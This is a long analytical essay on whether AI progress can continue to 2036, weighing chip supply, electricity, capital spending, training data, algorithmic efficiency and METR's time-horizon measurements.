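The share of the world's new AI chips that one run would need reaches 100% when 2^t is 100, which takes 6.6 years. Counting from December 2026, that is mid-2033. At these rates, all the AI chips ever sold have about 1.7 times the computing power of the latest year's output, so using older chips too would delay that point by about nine months.

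The largest training run's real share of a year's new computing power is probably below 1%. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100s, after the Nvidia chip that was most common in 2023 and 2024. The largest run it knows of, for the 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One H100 would take about 8,000 years to do that at its peak speed, and perhaps three times as long at the speeds chips reach in practice. Buyers added the equivalent of about 13 million H100s in 2025, so the run was equal to around 0.2% of what those chips could do in a year.

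Starting from 0.2%, the share of chips used by a single training run would reach 100% in nine years. But AI companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments, so one run can't use them all. If the practical limit is 20%, the share would reach it in 6.6 years. Training compute therefore can't keep growing at its present rate for the whole decade unless chip output grows much faster than it does now.

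### How leading companies outgrow the world's supply

For a few years, an AI company's computing power can grow faster than chip production if the company takes chips that others would have used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Even including Google, Meta and xAI, the leading developers probably used less than half. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other workloads.

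In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If the world's total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they reach 80% in about three years. Once they reach that share, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production does.

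According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic has also agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from its rival xAI. Competition for chips raised the hourly price of renting one by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

Companies can also move chips from other work into training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between serving users and research in 2025, and that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. OpenAI could therefore make its largest run several times bigger without buying more chips. But Epoch AI also finds that demand for the text that models process and produce is growing much faster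 than the capacity to supply it. Moving chips away from customers would reduce the revenue that pays for new data centres.

### Longer runs

Training for longer has almost reached its limit. A company that wants the best possible model by a given date must decide when to start. An early start gives more training time but commits the company to older chips and methods. Epoch AI's calculation assumes that performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, so a run that starts a year later gets about 4.05 times as much out of each day. The value of a run that lasts T years and ends on a fixed date is then proportional to

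T × 4.05^(−T)

This is largest when T = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.71 years, which agrees with Epoch AI's limit of 8.6 months. On the recent trend, runs would reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Faster progress shortens the best length for a training run, because methods go out of date sooner. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best length would be under six months. In a separate study of power demand, Epoch AI expects run length to grow by 10 to 20% a year through 2030. Once runs stop lengthening, training compute can keep growing fivefold a year only if developers add chips faster. Otherwise growth falls to about 3.6-fold a year.

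### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines processor dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of very fast memory. Advanced packaging joins them closely enough to exchange data at high speed. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory, but only about 12% of the supply of the most advanced processor dies.

Phones and computers use most of the dies that AI doesn't. AI companies can outbid the makers of those devices and get up to eight times as many dies without new factories. If AI needed 2.5 times as many dies each year than the year before, that reserve would last a little over two years, or longer if each die did more work. Packaging and fast memory have no comparable reserve, so manufacturers must expand production of both.

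Chip packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, but capacity has grown quickly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could package at most about 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and at least 65,000 two years later. Memory may now be the tighter constraint. Epoch AI finds that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, though part of the rise may come from designers putting more memory on each chip.

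The supply of AI chips can still grow quickly. The computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom ships for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. One good quarter for one supplier is weak evidence about the 2030s, but it is a reason not to assume the shortages of 2025 will last.

### Electricity and construction

The largest AI data centres now draw roughly a gigawatt (GW), enough for about a million American homes. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. These rates imply that computing capacity per watt grows about 1.4-fold each year.

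Better efficiency isn't enough to sustain the trend. If a 1 GW site's power demand doubled every ten months, it would reach about 4,100 GW in ten years, more than the world's average electricity use today. AI's total demand would become difficult to supply sooner. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, electricity use grows about 1.75-fold. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide. Starting from 30 GW, at that rate it would need a tenth of the world's present electricity by about 2031.

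Power limits at a single site matter less if developers can spread one training run across several sites and use spare power at each. Still, in a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI expected power to become a constraint by 2030. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that Epoch projected the leading machine of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW. Epoch thought electricity would be harder to find than chips or capital.

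Construction mostly affects how soon computing power can grow. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so companies have already started most of the large sites that will open by the end of 2028, and a surge in demand can't add many more before then. The plans that Epoch AI tracks suggest slower growth than a doubling every seven months, which would give a fourfold increase by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion, the largest of these plans, should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by then, about 2.5 times the current record. Companies may still announce or enlarge other sites, but projects also run late. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity behind schedule.

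### Money

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to invest $720 to $740 billion in the whole of 2026, mostly in computing, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Capital spending at large cloud companies has been growing by about 70% a year. If these four companies' spending kept growing at that rate, it would exceed $140 trillion in 2036, more than the world now produces in a year.

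They are already running short of their own cash. Epoch AI found that cash from operations at these four companies and Oracle grows by only 23% a year, and projected that their investment would overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. According to Fitzgerald's figures, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they took in that quarter. All of them remain profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. But to keep growing at this pace, they have to borrow or sell shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

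Lenders have so far been willing to finance more computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic secured nearly $50 billion of debt financing for a building programme it announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which helps make them, covers most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The largest portion covered by Broadcom pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without that cover pays 8.5%.

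Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, while The Information argues that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. The Information cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion and a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of demand by 2030, which together imply roughly $7 trillion of investment. Both views could be right if they apply to different years. Investors have shown that they will lend tens of billions to an AI company if a strong partner provides guarantees. It is unclear whether they would lend trillions every year, and larger guarantees would be less reassuring because the partners, Broadcom and Google, also depend on the AI boom.

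Companies are committing to spending many years ahead. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing lists $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, with some payments due as late as 2045. Only $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and most of the longer-term payments come after 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total leaves out an estimated $150 to $175 billion of further computing payments. Alphabet has $924 billion of purchase commitments of its own.

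These contracts make a sudden stop before 2028 less likely, since suppliers can plan and borrow against them. They are weaker evidence about the 2030s, because Anthropic can keep its promises only if its revenue grows enough, and a company that can't pay will renegotiate.

### Three paths to 2036

How much computing power AI gets by 2036 depends mainly on how much companies spend and how much performance each dollar buys. The three paths below start from the $777 billion that Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives for large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. All three assume that chips take a constant share of this spending, and that the largest training run's share of new chips rises from around 0.2% to 2% over the decade as leading companies take more of the supply and put more of it into training.

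| Path | Yearly spending | Yearly gain in performance per dollar | Computing power sold in 2036, compared with 2026 | Largest training run in 2036, compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Rises to $1.2 trillion by 2028, then stays flat | 36% | 33× | 330× |
| Middle | $1.1 trillion in 2027, then grows 15% a year to $3.9 trillion | 49% | 270× | 2,700× |
| Fast | Grows 68% a year until 2030, then 25% a year to $23 trillion | 49% | 1,600× | 16,000× |

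The slow path assumes that spending follows analysts' average forecast, which stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, and extends that forecast to 2036. It also assumes that performance per dollar improves at the lowest rate in Epoch AI's range. Growth could slow this much without a crisis if investors decided that a trillion dollars a year was enough. A financial crash, or a war or export ban that cut off chips, could slow it even more.

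Under the middle path, spending keeps rising but no longer grows faster than the companies' income. By 2036 it would equal about 3% of today's world output, up from less than 1% now. Electricity and memory would be expensive, but suppliers would have years to build power stations and factories.

The fast path continues the present growth in chip output until 2030, which Epoch AI considered feasible in 2025. Its 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, would probably be feasible by then. The fast path reaches that size only if the tenfold rise in the largest run's share happens by 2030 instead of 2036. The spending would be harder to achieve, passing $6 trillion in 2030, five times the analysts' forecast, and equaling nearly a fifth of the world's current output by 2036. Investors could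 hardly provide that much unless AI had already made the economy grow much faster, so the fast path assumes large economic effects and is not an independent reason to expect them.

The middle path is the most plausible. Analysts have underestimated spending before. The Next Web (2026) reports that their forecast of 2026 spending rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. The companies say they will spend more in 2027, which makes an early plateau less likely. But growth of 68% a year until 2030 would need several times as much outside money as anyone has yet raised for AI.

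On the middle path, training compute would grow 2,700-fold over the decade. At the recent rate of fivefold a year, that would take about five years, so the middle path is roughly half the present pace. The slow path is a little over a third of the present pace, and the fast path about 60%. Most of the slowdown would come after 2028, when the leading companies can no longer expand by taking chips from others. The middle path would still come fairly close to the roughly 10,000-fold growth in training compute since 2020, but over ten years instead of six. AI would then improve at a steady rate only if better methods made up for the slower growth in compute.

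## Whether data and better algorithms can sustain progress

Developers need training data as well as computing power. Pretraining uses human-written text, and forecasters have warned for years that developers would run out of it around now.

### How long human text will last

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later revised) is the best-known forecast. It estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of usable public text written by people, after discounting poor text and allowing for some repetition. It projects that, if trends continue, developers will be training on roughly that much text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

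A rough calculation gives similar dates. Pretraining takes about 6 FLOP for each token and each parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model). A common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of compute is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Together these give

training compute ≈ 6 × tokens × (tokens ÷ 20) = 0.3 × tokens²

At 300 trillion tokens, this comes to 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 54 times the compute used for Grok 4. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach that amount in two and a half years. On the middle path for computing power, which reaches 2,700-fold growth by 2036, it would take about five years. Many developers use more tokens per parameter than the rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. With 60 tokens per parameter, the middle path would reach the limit in under four years.

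Developers could still continue pretraining at that point by building larger models and repeating the same text, with diminishing returns. They have also learned to get more out of each token. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared small models trained on combinations of the public text collections and training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute of a frontier run, and the tests were fairly easy, so the split could differ for frontier models. But the result suggests that cleaning and selecting text has mattered at least as much as model design.

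### What models can learn without more human text

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training. A model can turn an encyclopedia article into questions and answers, which gives the next model more practice with the same facts. This adds nothing new about the world, and it can pass on the first model's mistakes. A model can also attempt thousands of mathematics problems and keep only the solutions that a checker accepts. The checker adds information by separating correct solutions from wrong ones.

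The supply of human text doesn't directly limit reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, because computers can generate programming and mathematics problems in almost unlimited numbers. However, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge and the later stages as what lets the model use it. Practice at verifiable tasks won't teach a model the side effects of a drug if they don't appear in its training text or tools.

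Synthetic data and checkable tasks are least useful for work whose results are private or slow to appear. Neither can show how a particular hospital schedules its operations, or whether a company's change of strategy had succeeded five years later. AI agents could gather such information while they work if their users agreed to share it, but some of it would still take years to arrive. A shortage of human text is therefore more likely to make AI's abilities uneven than to stop progress. AI could keep improving quickly at programming and mathematics while improving more slowly at management or medicine.

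Reinforcement learning also needs compute, so once it uses a large share of developers' training compute, it can grow only about as fast as their total supply. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that large-scale reinforcement learning may have sped up each leading company only once, to a faster but steady pace. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, as did Anthropic's in late 2025. METR, however, thinks AI's help with research explains most of Anthropic's recent speed-up.

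### What the loss curves show

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that help show whether pretraining has stalled. Both track loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Raschka explains that loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. If a model always gave the right token a probability of 40%, its loss would be −ln 0.40, or 0.92. At 47% it would be 0.76. OpenAI calls this log-perplexity.

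In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers progress in prediction central to understanding AI's advances and wants developers to use prediction loss in shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

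*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic's loss also drops steeply at the end of its curve, with a large fall for an unreleased model from November. It also reports that this model shows a clear gain in overall ability over Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

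Pretraining is improving quickly in the first year of the period when Villalobos and colleagues expected text to run short. The figures don't show why, because loss can fall when a developer uses more compute, better text or better algorithms. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's results plotted against training compute, which would help separate these causes.

The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. OpenAI measured 13 models on a small set of its own code, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes concerns that a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens affected the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so their scores on this test would overstate their general improvement. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) found that losses on web text, code and other material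 moved closely together in 19 models whose weights are public. This weakens Ord's objection, but OpenAI's models may differ from those 19. Anthropic's curve doesn't resolve the question, because Anthropic also measures loss on its own code.

Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. The table uses figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

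| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and the later stages of training. However, pretraining can improve without lowering prediction error if a developer uses a more efficient method to make a cheaper model instead of a stronger one.

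Ivanov fitted a straight-line formula to the 19 open models, all reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict each model's capability score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the pace of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Roughly half of the recent progress in these models therefore came from something other than better prediction.

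### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute developers need, after better methods, to reach the same performance. If a new method matches last year's best model with a sixth of the compute, efficiency has risen sixfold. Forecasters combine this with the growth of training runs:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

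A training run with five times as much compute as last year's and methods six times as efficient is as good as a run with 30 times as much compute and last year's methods.

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025). Tests go out of date quickly, so few cover both old and new models. Ho and colleagues linked the tests using models that had taken several of them, and placed all the models on a single scale of ability. They then compared how much training compute models from different years needed to reach the same level. Their estimate includes gains from anything that raises scores, such as better training text and reinforcement learning.

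Other estimates are lower. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year, but measured only how well models predict text. Multiplying Patel and Han's two factors gives a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Their experiments used only public recipes and text, so they leave out reinforcement learning and whatever leading companies keep secret.

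Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports the view that algorithms have improved very quickly. On 4 December 2026 he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, from 2025, used about five times that. Building a better model with less than a fifth of the compute about a year later is roughly what we would expect from sixfold annual gains in efficiency, although the two companies may never have been equally efficient.

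Smaller runs also need less text. By the earlier rule, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock. If better algorithms let developers keep their runs this small, human text could last well beyond 2032.

Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's models, but the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. The figure does include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter there guesses that some Claude models learned partly from a larger Claude model. If so, the figure for the smaller models leaves out the compute used to train the larger one.

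Epoch AI, by contrast, describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". The disagreement partly reflects the different periods considered. Training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, while Kaplan was writing about recent years. The disagreement also depends on how fast efficiency is estimated to grow. On a logarithmic scale, fivefold growth in compute and sixfold growth in efficiency contribute almost equally to effective compute. If efficiency grew only 2.5-fold, compute would contribute nearly two-thirds.

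If compute growth falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency still rises sixfold a year, effective compute will grow 15-fold a year instead of 30-fold. Ability seems to rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase brings a similar gain. Progress would therefore continue at about 80% of its present pace (ln 15 ÷ ln 30). This assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast with less compute.

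### How far better algorithms depend on compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They varied one part of a small model at a time, such as how it tracks word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes gave a gain of under tenfold, which was about the same for larger and smaller models.

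The switch from the LSTM to the transformer mattered far more. The transformer, introduced in 2017, processes all the tokens of a training passage at once, whereas the older LSTM processes them in order. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate an advantage of about 77-fold at compute levels typical of 2017. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so some of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may come from using an old invention in ever larger training runs.

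They reconstruct a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. The transformer accounts for 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounts for another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Both save more compute in larger training runs, so much of the measured progress might not have appeared if compute had stopped growing.

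Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, so their results for large models depend on a long extrapolation. The results also contradict *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found no sizable gains that grow with compute. But that study relied on past models, and newer models usually also had more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more compute. The experiments are better suited to separating the two.

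*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their finding and illustrates it with an extreme case. Let A be the quality of algorithms and T the training compute. The usual formula makes capability equal to A × T, so a tenfold improvement in algorithms is always worth ten times as much compute. The alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises too, and raising both to 1,000 makes capability a hundred times greater. Brilliant new algorithms would then be of little use without larger runs.

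But the paper suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute grew slowly, they would have more reason to look for methods that help at a fixed size. Patel and Han's results support this to some extent, since the 12-fold gain from better text appeared in very small runs. So does Kaplan's disclosure, because Claude models advanced the frontier with under 10²⁶ FLOP, without record-breaking runs. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence ends in 2023, before reasoning models, and provides little information about reinforcement learning.

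Even a method that works in small runs can take a lot of compute to discover. At realistic speeds, the largest known AI data centre could do 10²⁶ FLOP in just over a day, so single runs of that size can account for only a small part of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spends on computing each quarter. Researchers have to try many ideas, and one that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so the most informative experiments often need large amounts of compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

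Slower growth in compute would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress too, but by less than the extreme case implies. The table shows how much this matters, starting from sixfold annual gains in efficiency and assuming that the compute-dependent part of those gains slows in proportion to compute growth. The last two columns compare the pace of progress with the pace at today's 30-fold growth in effective compute.

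| Share of efficiency gains that depends on compute growth | Efficiency growth per year, middle path | Effective compute growth per year, middle path | Pace of progress, middle path | Pace of progress, slow path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6× | 13× | 76% | 70% |
| Half | 3.8× | 8.4× | 63% | 53% |
| All | 2.4× | 5.3× | 49% | 36% |

The middle row is a reasonable guess, although no study has measured the share for 2025 and 2026. The least certain assumption in all three rows is that researchers will keep finding improvements as valuable as recent ones. If efficiency grew only 2.5-fold a year, as it did from 2012 to 2023, the pace on the middle path would be about half today's, even if none of the gains depended on compute.

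On the middle path, the next ten years would bring roughly as much progress as five to seven and a half years at the present rate, not counting any help from AI in finding better algorithms. On Epoch AI's index, that would be a rise of about 70 to 105 points, compared with a gap of 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

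## Whether test results predict performance on real work

A rise of 70 to 105 points on Epoch AI's index would give AI more influence only if higher scores came with better work in offices, laboratories and government departments. Tests consist of self-contained problems with known answers, and most paid work does not. The best-known attempt to connect the two is METR's time horizon, which expresses ability in hours of skilled work instead of points. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as calling METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Many people who share METR's chart of time horizons take it to mean that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers.

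### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of software tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The easier ones, such as looking up a fact, take a person a few minutes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the method, one eight-hour task was to speed up a Python program by running it on a graphics chip.

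METR then times software engineers on these tasks, typically collecting about four attempts at each (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow engineer. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

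Next, a model attempts every task several times without help. METR records whether each attempt succeeds and ignores how long the model takes. It then fits a curve that relates success to human time:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, α is the model's overall ability, and β is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

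Time horizons depend heavily on the success rate required. METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply a β of about 0.57, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%. If the same β applied to today's best public models, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to about five hours at 80% success and six minutes at 99%. The 99% figure is very rough, since the formula is least reliable at the extremes, but high reliability matters for delegated decisions. An agent that succeeds half the time can save a programmer a lot of work if checking is quick, but a bank couldn't let it approve loans unsupervised.

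The S-shaped curve is a convenient description that doesn't explain why models fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, then tried a different curve, in which success decays exponentially with the time humans need. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar time horizons.

### How the trend has changed

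METR originally estimated in March 2025 that time horizons doubled every seven months. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time during 2025 at about 135 days. He had thought a horizon of eight hours might be possible by then, but GPT-5 fell well short. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the tasks and found faster growth. The latest figure is from Kinniment and colleagues.

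| Published | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months |
| August 2025 | 2025 to date | 4.4 months |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| November 2026 | Latest estimate | 3.6 months |

Some of these changes come from changes in the tasks, not the models. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it revised its set of tasks. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The November figure uses another set of tasks, which includes longer and more open-ended ones, so the rise in doubling time from 2.9 to 3.6 months is not good evidence of a slowdown.

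METR had to replace its tasks because models were solving nearly all of them. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered this much too low. METR measured 27 hours in November, which is close to her original prediction, perhaps because the new tasks are harder.

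Going from a 27-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours would take 6.2 doublings. That would take about 22 months at the current rate, 44 months if horizons doubled every seven months, and a little over six years if they doubled once a year, which is slower than they have ever grown in METR's data. The trend could therefore slow to less than a third of its present speed and still reach a working year before December 2036.

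### Problems with measuring longer tasks

Two statistical reanalyses support the growth rate of time horizons but cast doubt on what individual horizons mean. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve, assuming only that difficulty rises with human time. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

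Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight-line version did, on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement was for older models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their result matters more for forecasting, because METR's public data stop at tasks of about 30 hours and nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond that. If the curve has another flat stretch there, a small improvement in the models could raise horizons from 30 hours to 300, while a steep stretch could make horizons stall even as the models improved steadily.

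The human times are uncertain too. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date when AI reaches a one-working-year horizon by only about four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers. If it had, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the real trend would be steeper than the published one.

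In January 2026 METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing people on more long tasks would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. Doing the same with 2,000-hour tasks would take 200,000 hours and cost more than $60 million. Even if the trend continues, METR probably won't be able to confirm it this way for much longer.

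The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score, doesn't require measuring how long tasks take people, but its points can't be converted directly into hours of work or any other outside unit. Equal gains in score may also not be equally important. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where going from no success to a 1% success rate could matter more than every later improvement.

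### What happens when OpenAI's researchers delegate tasks

Even in programming, work that passes an automatic test may not be acceptable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench, because the code was poor or broke their projects' conventions. A score of 80% could therefore correspond to 40% of problems solved to a maintainer's satisfaction. Maintainers reject people's code as well, so this doesn't mean that AI's work is half as good as people's.

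OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) provides the most direct evidence about real work. It looked at tasks that OpenAI's researchers had handed to coding agents. Without anyone intervening, the agents finished 46% of the tasks estimated at two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR's results would suggest a much higher rate. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 86% of three-hour tasks.

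The results also varied by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking a training run but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. This may be because inference code has to fit into a large existing system, while a benchmark task usually comes with everything the model needs. Vague goals are a less likely cause, because a computer can test whether inference code works.

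Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the November figures if the tasks researchers actually assign are less well defined. Cotra notes that agents elsewhere have written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, but that these projects had unusually precise specifications. Whether an agent succeeds may depend more on how clearly the task is described than on how long it would take a person.

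OpenAI's researchers are also better placed than most users to get good results from AI. They know how the models work, and the heaviest users spend $23,000 a day on computing for coding agents, according to Udinmwen. Few accounting firms or hospitals would spend that much, so they could get worse results from the same models.

### How far apart tests and real work are

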